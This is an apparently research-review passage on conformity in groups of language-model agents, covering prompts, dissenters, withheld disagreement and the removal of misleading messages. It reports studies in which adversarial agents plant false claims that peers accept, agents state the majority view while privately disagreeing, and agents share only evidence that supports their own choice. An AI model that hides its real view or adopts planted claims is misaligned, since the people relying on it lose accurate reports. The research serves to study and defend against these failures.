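Whether a prompt improves accuracy depends on how often the agent is right when it disagrees with its peers. Consider only the questions on which the peers are unanimous, the agent disagrees, and one side is right. Let *q* be the share of these on which it is the agent. On MMLU, Reflection changes the agent's accuracy on these questions by

7.9*q* − 15.3(1 − *q*)

percentage points. This is zero when *q* = 15.3 / (7.9 + 15.3), or about 0.66. Reflection pays only if the agent is the correct party in more than about 66% of its disagreements with unanimous peers.

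An honest group rarely meets that condition. In the yes-or-no example, the agent was right 32% of the time against four independent peers, and at that rate Reflection would lower its accuracy by about eight points. Against four copies of one source, the agent was right 61% of the time, and Reflection would still lower its accuracy by about one point.

The condition is even harder to meet in a group of equals. Suppose five independent agents are each right 70% of the time on questions with two options. The probability that a given agent is right and the other four are wrong is 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.6%. The probability that it is wrong and the other four are right is 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 7.2%. An agent that disagrees with the other four is therefore right only about 7% of the time.

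If an attacker controls all the peers and always makes them lie, however, *q* is 100% and the agent gains the full 7.9 points. For groups of copies that share a misconception, *q* falls somewhere in between and depends on how often the agent avoids an error that all its peers make.

The break-even point on MMLU is 53% for Question Distillation, 68% for Empowered Persona and 69% for Anchored Reconsideration. For Reflection, it is also about 66% on GPQA, but 44% on SimpleQA. These estimates come from averages over very different models. At the extremes of the confidence intervals, Reflection's break-even point on MMLU could be anywhere from 50% to 81%.

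A designer may also have reason to treat losing a right answer as worse than missing a correction, since the first enlarges the wrong majority that other agents see and the second leaves the majority right. If it were three times as bad, Reflection would break even at 39%.

### Harmful and beneficial changes

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared changes from right to wrong answers with changes from wrong to right in four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, read six scripted peers' answers and answered again, with their first answer still in the conversation. In a mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

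| Peers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong, same answer | 62.9% | not applicable |
| All right | not applicable | 51.5% |

Compared with mixed peers, peers who were unanimously wrong added 47.3 points of harm, while peers who were unanimously right added 18.8 points of benefit. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They suggest this may be because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and because the peers gave no explanations that might have helped.

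The choice of baseline probably contributes too. In the mixed condition, the right answer had three votes, more than any other, so the mixed peers were a mild influence towards the truth. They would have prevented some harmful changes and produced some beneficial ones, so comparing against this baseline makes the harm from wrong peers look larger and the benefit from right peers look smaller.

Without that baseline, the asymmetry is less clear. Hussain and Nielbo's models gave up 25.1% of their right answers on MMLU but corrected 59.6% of their wrong ones, and on GPQA the figures were 58.9% and 70.0%. Among Qu and colleagues' own models, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it followed its peers nearly every time. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and corrected only 5.0%.

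Switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change an agent's accuracy, but it can still harm the group by turning scattered errors, which a vote might have outweighed, into one shared error. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to it, compared with 20.7% that changed to one of the peers' wrong answers in the mixed condition.

Qu and colleagues also tested two general reasoning prompts. With chain of thought, the model wrote a short rationale before and after it saw its peers' answers. With reflect-then-revise, it answered as usual and then had another chance to reconsider, given the whole conversation. The baselines in this table are slightly higher because they include runs in which one peer had a title such as "team leader".

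| Prompt | Right answers lost to wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Chain of thought | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflect-then-revise | 41.2% | 33.4% |

The chain-of-thought and reflect-then-revise prompts both blocked many corrections, but they offered a better trade-off than Reflection did on MMLU, with break-even points of about 42% and 46% respectively. The models had been losing nearly two-thirds of their right answers, so there was a lot of harm to prevent.

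When all the peers were right, the model kept 50.3% of its wrong answers with chain of thought, compared with 27.4% without it. Its first rationale remained in the conversation, which seems to have made it stick to its first answer.

The reflect-then-revise prompt mostly returned models to their first answer. It reversed 41.1% of the harmful changes caused by wrong peers and 27.7% of the beneficial changes caused by correct peers. These figures suggest that the prompt was slightly selective, although Qu and colleagues describe it as making models uniformly more conservative.

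### Recognising a harmful change

A designer could let agents change their answers freely and then cancel only the harmful changes, instead of making all changes less likely. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, explains that this is difficult because a change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. A filter for harmful changes can therefore be no better than the available evidence about whether the first answer was right.

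Hu measured that evidence with AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The signals were the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to its answers, and its internal activity. Across six model families, the best signal scored between 0.64 and 0.89. In one series, it scored no higher for the larger models than for the middle-sized ones.

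A filter that caught about 95% of harmful changes also blocked most of the beneficial ones. Combining several signals worked no better than using the best one alone. A classifier given the model's explanation for changing its answer scored 0.46, no better than chance, so these explanations were as uninformative as those Weng and colleagues collected.

Hu also adjusted the models' internal activity along the direction that separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Moderate adjustments either affected harmful and beneficial changes nearly equally or barely affected them. The strongest adjustment, on Qwen2.5-3B, cut harmful changes by 63 points and beneficial ones by 30. Hu does not consider this a usable filter because it blocks so many beneficial changes. By the break-even calculation, however, it would improve accuracy overall whenever the agent was right in more than about 32%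 of the disagreements. The result holds for only one small model, and Llama-3.1-8B showed nothing comparable, but it shows that a filter can be useful without being very selective.

The formula also overstates the accuracy lost when a filter blocks changes of answer. Hu counts every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, but on a question with several options the new answer can be wrong too, and blocking that change doesn't reduce accuracy. In about a third of Hao and colleagues' cases of strict conformity, both the old and new answers were wrong.

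### Groups that start out wrong

Hu next had groups of agents answer questions and revise their answers over three rounds. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus on 71% to 100% of questions, depending on the run, while groups that started mostly wrong did so on 0% to 32%. The gap on ARC-Challenge was similar.

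A simple formula predicts where the outcome tips. Let *p* be the share of agents that start with the right answer, μ the share of the wrong agents that agree on the most popular wrong answer, and *r* the average confidence of wrong agents divided by that of right ones. The two largest camps balance when *p* = μ*r*(1 − *p*), which gives

*p** = μ*r* / (1 + μ*r*).

Hu measured averages of 0.61 for μ and 0.95 for *r*, which put *p** at about 37%, and the outcomes did change near that point. A correct minority can therefore win only if the wrong agents are divided among different answers. The formula is only a rough guide, since hiding the agents' confidence from one another made no difference to the results.

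The tipping point helps explain why Hu found no improvement between 6 and 24 agents. Added copies of the same model are about as likely to start with the right answer as the existing ones, so the group stays on the same side of the tipping point.

Groups of mixed models also did worse than their best member. In three runs on TruthfulQA, groups of three different models were right 60% to 66% of the time, while their best member was right 71% to 77% of the time. A designer who knows which model is best therefore has a reason to use it alone. This doesn't show that diversity is useless, because the comparison was with the best member and not with a group of identical models.

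Hu also simulated a filter that cancelled harmful changes in groups where wrong agents outnumbered right ones by at least four to one. The filter needed an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent nearly all of the wrong consensuses. At 0.89, the highest AUROC Hu had measured, 41% of them remained.

A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a mixed one, so a program that summarises the peers' answers should not leave out the minority and make the group look unanimous. But showing disagreement also reduces helpful corrections. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, unanimous right peers corrected 51.5% of wrong answers, while mixed peers corrected only 32.7%.

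Hu's other recommendations have less evidence. Retrieved documents, tools and outside verifiers would give the group information it lacked, but Hu did not test any of them in these groups. In a preliminary test, Hu asked one model to state in advance what would justify changing its answer. About 37% of its 76 harmful changes broke that commitment. Hu gives no such figure for beneficial changes, so it is unclear whether enforcing the commitment would help.

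### Whether wording can separate right peers from wrong ones

Hussain and Nielbo argue that an agent needs new information, not new wording, to gain on both rates. Their argument has three premises:

1. Right peers and wrong peers produce text that looks the same.
2. The agent has no other evidence about which side is right.
3. An instruction adds no such evidence.

If all three premises held exactly, an instruction could change how often an agent yields to its peers overall, but it could not make the agent more receptive to right peers than to wrong ones. Each premise holds in some settings but not others.

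The agent usually has other evidence, because it knows something about the question. Hu's scores are well above chance, and on MMLU the agents kept right answers more often than wrong ones. In principle, an instruction could help by making the agent rely on its own knowledge when it is sure and on its peers when it isn't. The failure of Anchored Reconsideration suggests that this is hard, but the test was unfavourable. The prompt did not include the agent's first answer, so the agent could not see the answer it was supposed to keep. On the multiple-choice sets, nearly all the models also had no room to write the specific reason that Anchored Reconsideration required, or the reconsideration that Reflection required.

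Qu and colleagues' models could see their first answers, and with chain of thought they could also write out a rationale, but they still lost many corrections. This makes it less likely that the format alone produced the trade-off. However, the study used four small models, and its prompts were not written to make them weigh their own confidence.

An instruction contains no evidence about the answer, but it can lead the agent to produce some, such as a correct calculation that was not in its peers' messages. The argument therefore applies only to instructions that change an agent's attitude towards its peers.

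Hussain and Nielbo also tested only one wording of each prompt, in a single exchange. Reflection and Question Distillation originally involved several turns, and they acknowledge that the full versions might perform differently. They showed that these particular prompts improve one rate while worsening the other across many models, but not that every wording must do so.

The premise that right and wrong peers look alike was true by design in their experiment, because the four scripted peers used the same sentences in both cases and only the answer changed. On the multiple-choice sets, a fixed formula picked the wrong option without regard to how tempting it was. Live peers are more likely to agree on a tempting mistake, which could lower resistance. They also give reasons, express doubts and make visible errors, any of which could help an agent judge them, but agents do not necessarily use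 these clues well. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, reading the peers' reasoning led GPT-4o away from right answers slightly more often than towards them.

A job title is an even poorer clue to whether an answer is right. When Qu and colleagues raised the number of peers with titles such as "research director" from one to five, models moved to the answer those peers endorsed about 30 percentage points more often if it was right and 28 points more often if it was wrong. The six peers always split between those with titles and those without, so each new title also added a vote for that answer. Part of the increase must therefore come from the number of votes.

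A record of how peers answered earlier questions can be more informative. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent five earlier rounds of its peers' answers, without an answer key. The agent first read only this history and wrote a profile of each peer. It then answered a new question using the profiles and the peers' current answers. In the hardest version, one of the four peers was always right and the other three gave wrong answers supported by subtly flawed reasoning.

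When the agent saw only the peers' final answers, the profiles raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 84.4% to 97.8%, and GPT-5.2's from 85.6% to 88.9%. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90.0% to 100%, while GPT-5-mini fell from 87.5% to 85.0%. The MMLU-Pro test had only 90 questions and the GPQA test only 40, so one GPQA question is worth 2.5 points. Still, the larger gains show that an agent can tell right peers from wrong ones when it knows something about their past.

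These results depend on one peer always being reliable. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues trained small models in groups where one of two peers was always right, and then made both peers wrong. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73.0% to 5.4% when it saw only the peers' answers. Xu and colleagues' training had the opposite fault, since examples of resisting false claims taught Llama3.1-8B to reject good guidance. Both models learned policies that suited the mix of right and wrong peers in their training and failed when that mix changed.

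An accurate record of peers' past reliability can still mislead an agent when their behaviour changes. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the peers' roles, so that the reliable one was now wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 points. Weng and colleagues' Trust protocol exploits the same weakness. Agents may also use a record without benefiting from it. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), agents were given a summary of how their earlier choices had turned out and chose which of six answers to read. The memory changed whom they consulted, but the study detected no improvement in their answers.

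## Adding a single dissenter

An agent that can't tell right peers from wrong ones may still keep more of its correct answers if its peers don't all agree. In Asch's classroom, one partner who answered correctly removed most of the yielding. A group of agents can get its disagreement from three sources:

- A correct dissenter gives the right answer while the other peers agree on a wrong one. An experimenter can script such a peer, but a designer without an answer key can only hope that the group contains one.
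- A devil's advocate has to contradict the majority, whether or not the majority is right.
- A voicing rule requires any agent that privately disagrees with the group to say so. If nobody disagrees, nobody objects.

The argument for adding a dissenter has three premises:

1. Agents yield because their peers are unanimous.
2. A single dissenting voice is enough to break this effect.
3. An agent that no longer faces a unanimous group judges the answers on their merits.

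If all three held, what the dissenter said would hardly matter. A devil's advocate would help about as much as a correct dissenter, and a wrong dissenter would not stop an agent from accepting a correction.

### A right answer or another wrong one

Hussain and Nielbo tested both kinds of dissenter on their 23 models. When a correct peer replaced one of four wrong ones, conformity fell by 7.5 points on MMLU, 8.8 on GPQA and 16.0 on SimpleQA. At least 21 of the 23 models conformed less on each benchmark. The effect is much weaker than in Asch's experiments, where a partner removed at least three-quarters of the yielding. In the models, the correct peer removed between 16% and 33%.

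In the Devil's Advocate condition, the dissenting peer gave a different wrong answer. Resistance rose by 1.5 points on MMLU, fell by 0.7 on GPQA and rose by 0.1 on SimpleQA, and all three changes could be due to chance. On MMLU, 14 of the 23 models kept fewer correct answers than against a unanimous majority. When the other three peers were right, the dissenter lowered receptivity by 3.7 points on MMLU and GPQA and by 1.0 on SimpleQA. Only the MMLU drop was statistically significant, and only barely.

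Contrary to the first premise, Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a dissenter helps because of what it says, not because it breaks the unanimity. They cite a similar 1969 finding in people by the psychologists Vernon Allen and John Levine. A partner who gave the subject's own answer lowered conformity on every type of question, while a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority lowered it only on some.

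The comparison between the two dissenters is inexact because conformity measures switches to the majority's answer, while resistance measures correct answers kept. An agent that drops the right answer for the advocate's wrong one hasn't conformed to the majority, but it is still wrong. This may be why *Conformity in Large Language Models*, which introduced the method, found that a dissenter with a different wrong answer did reduce conformity. That reduction could still help a group, since a vote can outweigh scattered errors more easily than a shared one.

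A correct dissenter also replaces a wrong peer, so part of its effect may come from leaving the agent with three wrong peers instead of four. Hussain and Nielbo did not test three wrong peers alone, but their other results allow an estimate. On MMLU, models conformed 11.2% of the time with one wrong peer and 22.8% with four. If each extra peer adds the same amount, three would produce 18.9%. The actual rate with three wrong peers and a correct one was 15.3%, so the right answer itself would account for 3.6 points of the 7.5-point drop from 22.8%. By the same estimate, it would account for 2.7 points of the 8.8-point drop on GPQA and 6.6 of the 16.0 on SimpleQA. Its share would be larger if each extra wrong peer added less than the one before.

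These experiments also do not establish that a dissenter has to be right to help. The correct dissenter always agreed with the answer the model had given alone, and it may have helped because of that agreement rather than because it was correct. Testing this would require adding a peer that supports an agent's wrong answer against a correct majority, and such a peer might well make the agent harder to correct.

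With people, it also matters whether the dissenter means it. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions to a problem when one member really held the minority view than when a member only played devil's advocate. The study measured the quality of people's thinking, not how often they yielded, so the result bears mainly on the third premise. An agent that sees only a peer's answer can't tell whether the peer means it unless the prompt mentions the role. Hussain and Nielbo's prompt didn't mention it, so insincerity can't explain why their advocate failed.

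### One ally among seven peers

Soffer and colleagues found no average benefit even from a correct dissenter, which they call an ally. They tested twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, showing each model only the answers of seven peers. When the fourth peer gave the right answer instead of the majority's wrong one, average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%. The 95% confidence interval for this change was −1.4 to +3.0 percentage points.

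The average combines increases and decreases in conformity. Five of the twelve models conformed more with an ally, with increases of 9.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Soffer and colleagues then added more allies, each replacing a wrong peer. The table shows average conformity on the eight tasks where they tested every number of allies.

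| Correct peers among the seven | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The smaller models mostly kept following the wrong answer until the correct peers were close to a majority (four of the seven). They seem to respond to the number of votes on each side, so breaking the unanimity does little by itself. The larger models conformed less with each correct peer added, but the first removed only about 15% of their conformity. The second premise, that one dissenter is enough, therefore fails for both groups.

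### Why the two results differ

Model size explains part of the conflict. Eight of the twelve models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment have 14 billion parameters or fewer, while Hussain and Nielbo tested no model with fewer than 14 billion. A correct dissenter reduced conformity among the larger models in both experiments.

The number of peers probably also matters. One dissenter made up a quarter of the peers in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment but only a seventh in Soffer and colleagues'. Two allies among the seven, a share closer to a quarter, cut the larger models' conformity from 7.1% to 4.3%. This 39% drop is similar to the 33% drop that Hussain and Nielbo measured on MMLU. But the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters conformed slightly more with two allies than with none.

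Both experiments replaced a wrong peer with the dissenter, so replacement can't explain the difference between their results. It makes the smaller models' behaviour more puzzling, because some conformed more despite facing one fewer wrong peer and one more correct peer. Perhaps seven identical answers look copied, and one different answer makes the other six look like independent judgements. Soffer and colleagues did not test this explanation.

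Size can't be the whole explanation either. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, one dissenting peer helped Llama3-70B but raised the error rate of the similarly sized Qwen2-72B. The largest increases in Soffer and colleagues' experiment were also in Qwen models, so differences in training may contribute. But that experiment had too few models of equal size from different developers to separate the effects of training and size.

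Other studies also reached conflicting results, according to Soffer and colleagues. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina and colleagues, 2026) used visual tasks and found that even a small share of correct peers reduced conformity. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions and found that a single correct ally increased conformity in most of their models.

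### Who the dissenter is

Soffer and colleagues also varied the group labels of the majority and the ally. The labels divided participants by arbitrary colour, by model family, or into AI systems and humans. The table averages conformity over the three divisions.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the agent's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the agent's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
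| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally with the same label as the majority made no detectable difference to conformity. An ally from the agent's own group reduced conformity to a majority of outsiders by about 2.5 points. But when the majority came from the agent's group and the ally did not, the ally's correct answer raised conformity to the majority's wrong answer by 4.6 points. With an AI majority and a human ally, conformity rose from 17.4% to 20.0%. Soffer and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that decides which review comments to act on when several AI reviewers have approved a change and a human reviewer then objects.

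Labels that claimed a safety credential had a larger effect. In these tests, the prompt described some participants as "safety-audited" or "safety-aligned" and the others as lacking that status. When the agent and the wrong majority both had the credential, conformity was 23.5% without an ally, 20.6% with a correct ally that also had the credential, and 35.8% with a correct ally that lacked it.

This increase isn't justified, even if an agent has good reason to trust an uncredentialed peer less. An unreliable peer's support is still weak evidence for an answer, unless the peer names wrong answers more often than right ones. The ally supported the answer that the agent had given alone, and it replaced a peer that had opposed that answer. An agent that judged the answers on their merits, as the third premise requires, would not have become more likely to abandon its own.

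This is a problem for designers who add a model from a different developer to get independent errors. If the prompt names each peer's model family, it marks the added model as an outsider, and that model's objection may strengthen the majority. Leaving out the labels avoids the effect but also hides any information they carry about reliability.

### When agents withhold their disagreement

A scripted dissenter speaks once and can't persuade anyone with evidence. In a live discussion, an agent may hold information the others need and may also keep its disagreement to itself. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this situation mathematically and compares the model with discussions among nine language models.

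In their mathematical model, each agent has a private answer and a public one, each of which can be right or wrong. When the visible majority contradicts an agent's private answer, the agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate. It then adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. An agent that states its own answer reconsiders with probability ρ times the share of visible answers that differ from its own. After reconsidering, it holds the right answer with probability *r*.

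Suppose a few agents are right in a group that is almost entirely wrong. The agents that withhold their answer abandon it at a rate of *ca*. The rest, a share of 1 − *c*, speak up and face disagreement from everyone they can see, so each switches to the wrong answer with probability ρ(1 − *r*). But their statements also make wrong agents reconsider, which gains about ρ*r* right agents for each one that speaks. The net gain for each speaking agent is

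γ = ρ*r* − ρ(1 − *r*) = ρ(2*r* − 1).

The right minority grows if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* must be below

*c** = γ / (γ + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5, ρ = 1 and *r* = 0.8, for example, γ is 0.6 and *c** is about 55%. A correct minority can then win over the group if agents withhold their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

This result depends on *r* being above one half, which is the third premise expressed as a number. If reconsidering leads to the wrong answer more often than the right one, γ is negative and open disagreement is harmful. With *r* = 0.4 and the other values unchanged, a consensus on the right answer is stable only if agents withhold their disagreement more than about 29% of the time.

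In Mansuri and colleagues' main experiment, five agents had to choose the job candidate with more positive findings. All five read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also had private notes. Together, the five agents' notes favoured the stronger candidate, but most agents would choose the weaker one based only on what they saw themselves. In each of three rounds, each agent published a recommendation and could share one of its findings. It gave its private answer in a separate call.

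Some groups were told to state their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else, some were given no such instruction, and some were told that the team valued agreement. Withholding increased with the pressure to agree. The gain from discussion (the accuracy of the final majority minus that of a vote before the discussion) shrank as the withholding rate rose relative to *c**. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench, a set of problems that no agent can solve alone, and on a set of medical diagnoses, but it was unclear on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents. On MuSiQue, agents that reconsidered moved away from the right answer more often than towards it in every setting.

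### Making agents state their private answer

Mansuri and colleagues also came close to testing a voicing rule. In experiments with four models, the program replaced each agent's public answer with its private one, so that no disagreement stayed hidden. In another condition, it replaced the public answer with the visible majority's. Making agents repeat the majority's answer almost eliminated the gain from discussion. Publishing their private answers increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private.

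Much of what the study counts as withholding was probably not hidden dissent. The count includes every case where an agent privately opposed the majority in one round and stated the majority's answer in the next, even if its private answer had also changed. In the reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, both the shared evidence and the agent's new private answer supported the majority in most of these cases, so the agents may have revised their answers.

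The mathematical model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start. These recoveries happened when agents shared their private findings, and the model doesn't include evidence. GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion than the reasoning models because it shared more of the decisive findings, while the reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own choice. Requiring agents to share their evidence might therefore help more than only requiring them to state their answer, although Mansuri and colleagues did not test this.

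A study of people also suggests that the information behind a disagreement matters. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave three-person groups a hiring problem with the same structure. Groups whose members initially disagreed solved it more often than groups that agreed on a wrong candidate, even when no member started with the right one. Groups in which one member favoured the right candidate did better still. A wrong dissenter can evidently help when members have information to exchange, but the scripted peers in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment had none.

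A voicing rule reveals the most in groups where most agents hide what they think. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave 80% of its agents a private objection to a policy, a mistaken impression of what the others wanted, and the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in". GPT-4o-mini's conformity rate stayed between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents, even though most of the agents objected. Because the prompt told agents to fit in, this doesn't show how often they would hide an objection without that instruction.

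Ni and Zou found that agents that yield may still represent their original premise, but agents' private answers can also be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' groups, many agents privately adopted the false answer without endorsing it in public, and a voicing rule would have made more of these answers public.

### An objector in a group that is usually right

Suppose a group is right in 80 of 100 cases and a devil's advocate always contradicts it. With two options per question, the advocate supports the wrong answer in 80 cases and the right one in 20. With four options, if the advocate picks at random among the other three, it supports the right answer in only about seven cases.

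The advocate may still be worth having, because the group can ignore a bad objection. With two options, the advocate improves the group's accuracy only if the share of wrong decisions it corrects is more than four times the share of right decisions it overturns. With four options, the ratio must exceed twelve, assuming that the advocate can correct the group only by naming the right answer.

Hussain and Nielbo's rates allow a rough estimate for a single agent. Take 100 MMLU questions on which the agent disagrees with its unanimous peers, with the peers right on 80 and the agent right on the other 20. Without an advocate, the agent's expected number of right final answers is

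80 × 0.596 + 20 × 0.749 ≈ 62.7.

When one of the peers is a devil's advocate, it is

80 × 0.559 + 20 × 0.764 ≈ 60.0.

The agent gives nearly three fewer correct answers with the advocate. Even an objector that gave the right answer whenever the peers were wrong would lower the number of correct answers. If it raised resistance by 7.5 points, matching the drop in conformity that Hussain and Nielbo measured, the agent would keep 1.5 more right answers but miss 3.0 more corrections. The gains from such an objector would equal the losses only if the agent was right in about a third of the disagreements.

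The loss of receptivity could be anywhere from almost nothing to 7.5 points. The estimate excludes questions that the agent and all its peers answered correctly from the start, where a dissenter can only do harm.

A voicing rule produces fewer false alarms, because agents object only when they disagree. But in a group of equals, a lone objector is still usually wrong, because the others seldom all make a mistake that it avoids. Its objection is worth much more if it has seen something the others haven't, such as a finding in the hiring task.

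### Minorities that persist

A dissenter that keeps its position has more chances to influence a discussion, whether it is right or wrong. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied which minority prevails when no answer is right. They put 24 agents in a group, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model, and gave each model its own meaningless five-letter label. Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had heard, and started with 20 copies of its own model's label. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, had one say a label and added that label to the other's memory.

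In all seven model families, the group most often settled on the label the most capable model had started with. With the Gemma 4 models, this happened in 78% of trials. When the three models came from different families but were nearly the same size, the group settled on their respective starting labels in 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, not far from the third expected for each by chance.

Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how strongly a model follows the majority in its own memory. A larger model says the most common label there more often than that label's share of the memory, so it goes on repeating its original label while other labels slowly enter. They estimated this strength at 3.44 for the largest Gemma model and 2.52 for the smallest. In their equation, a label spreads when its share of what the agents say, multiplied by the strength of the model that introduced it, exceeds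 the average for the group. For a contest between only those two labels, the larger model's label would spread from any share *x* where

3.44*x* > 2.52(1 − *x*),

or above about 42%. A more capable minority could therefore overcome a slightly larger majority, but a lone dissenter among 24 agents starts at about 4% and would lose.

These labels were arbitrary, so the experiment doesn't show that a capable model could spread a false claim as easily. The equation also assumes that every agent gradually changes its answer. Huang and colleagues' adversaries had instructions not to change theirs, and a single adversary misled nearly half of the other agents in its group. Like these adversaries, a devil's advocate that never concedes would argue for a wrong answer whenever the group was right.

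## Cooling-off periods before a claim is accepted

A designer can make an agent wait before it accepts a claim. People may calm down, think again or ask a friend during such a pause. A language model does nothing until a program sends it another prompt, and its weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. If a prompt sent an hour later contains the same text, the model gives each possible answer with the same probability as before.

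A delay can therefore help only if something else changes. The program can clear the context, which is the text the model reads. New evidence can arrive. Or the program can block action on the claim until something has checked it. Designers could mean any of four things by a cooling-off period:

- Idle waiting means that the agent waits and then answers again from the same text.
- Waiting with peer messages removed means that the program deletes some or all of the peers' messages before it asks again.
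- Holding a claim outside shared memory means that other agents can't read or use it until it passes a check.
- Postponing the vote means that the agents discuss the question for more rounds before the program takes their decision.

No published experiment seems to have made agents wait for a set time and counted the false claims this prevented, so the evidence is indirect. *Dreaming Is Not a Bug* (2026) proposes the closest thing to a literal cooling-off period, for AI companions that share templates of their interactions. After a template passes an audit, no agent can read it for 3 to 14 days. The wait makes it harder to trace a template back to a particular user or to time an attack, but it doesn't test whether the content is true.

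### Idle waiting

In Hu and Qu's tests, repeating a wrong answer in the prompt overturned far more correct answers than simply asking for a double-check did. A cooling-off period spent only waiting leaves any such repetitions in the prompt.

Filling the pause with other text is unlikely to do much to undo a false claim either, because the length of added text seems to matter far less than its content. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested two models that answer questions about pictures. Their accuracy stayed close to 100% when each round began with a long neutral paragraph, but fell much further with a single misleading paragraph of similar length.

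Waiting could even make things worse in a live group, because the other agents keep writing during the pause. An agent that saw two endorsements of a claim before the pause might see six afterwards, all repeating the same source.

### Postponing the vote

More rounds give agents time to find mistakes, but they also give a majority time to win over the rest. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups that began with some disagreement. By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the groups that debated were unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents reflected on their answers without debating. Groups usually settled on the answer that had the most support at the start, even when it was wrong.

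A program that stops as soon as all agents agree can still accept a false claim. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. By the third round, they had agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%). A program that stops at the first consensus accepts all of these wrong answers, and one that waits longer will correct few of them if the agents have stopped changing their answers.

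Waiting can prevent a decision based on a brief majority. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) raises the question of how to tell when agreement is stable enough to act on. In its example, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, but either of the two that agree may revise its answer in the next round. A program could require a majority to last for several rounds, which would filter out accidental agreement but not a shared mistake.

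Longer discussions also fail to bring out information that agents keep to themselves. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gave each agent only part of the evidence and let groups talk for 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds. Even at the best length, accuracy was 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when agents had all the evidence from the start. Telling agents to share everything they knew raised accuracy to 46.7%, so in this case sharing more information helped more than extra time.

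### Removing the messages and asking again

Clearing the context has a much larger effect. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) used recorded conversations in which agents scheduled meetings through shared message boards. Adversarial agents had falsely claimed that one participant would be travelling all week, and in the 220 cases that qualified for analysis, another agent had accepted the claim. Chidichimo deleted some of the messages and asked the same agents again whether the participant was travelling.

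| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most necessary message | 50% |
| Random messages, as many as the method selected | 41% |
| Messages selected by the method | 2% |

The selected removals also raised correct answers from 18% to 80%. On average, the method removed 8.2 of 16.8 messages.

All these agents had accepted the claim earlier, but when they reread the whole conversation, only 58% of their answers were false. Some decline is normal when agents are chosen for giving a certain answer and then asked again, because their answers vary. Some of the original model settings were also unavailable, which may have affected the result. To test whether waiting alone helps, experimenters would need a second group that answers again immediately. Otherwise, they would attribute this decline to the pause.

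To choose the messages, the method measures how much support each set of them gives the false answer. It divides the probability of the false answer by that of the alternative and takes the logarithm to base 2. The result, *h*, is in bits, and the method limits it to between 0 and 4. Each message *i* then gets two scores:

necessity = *h*(all messages) − *h*(all except *i*),

sufficiency = *h*(*i* alone) − *h*(no messages).

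Suppose three messages each say that the participant is away, and any one of them is enough to make the false answer 16 times as likely as the true one. Support for the false answer is then 4 bits if any of the messages remain and 0 if all three are removed. Each message has a sufficiency of 4 bits but a necessity of 0, because the other two provide the same support without it. The method classified 188 of the 220 cases as redundant in this way, which explains why removing one message had so little effect.

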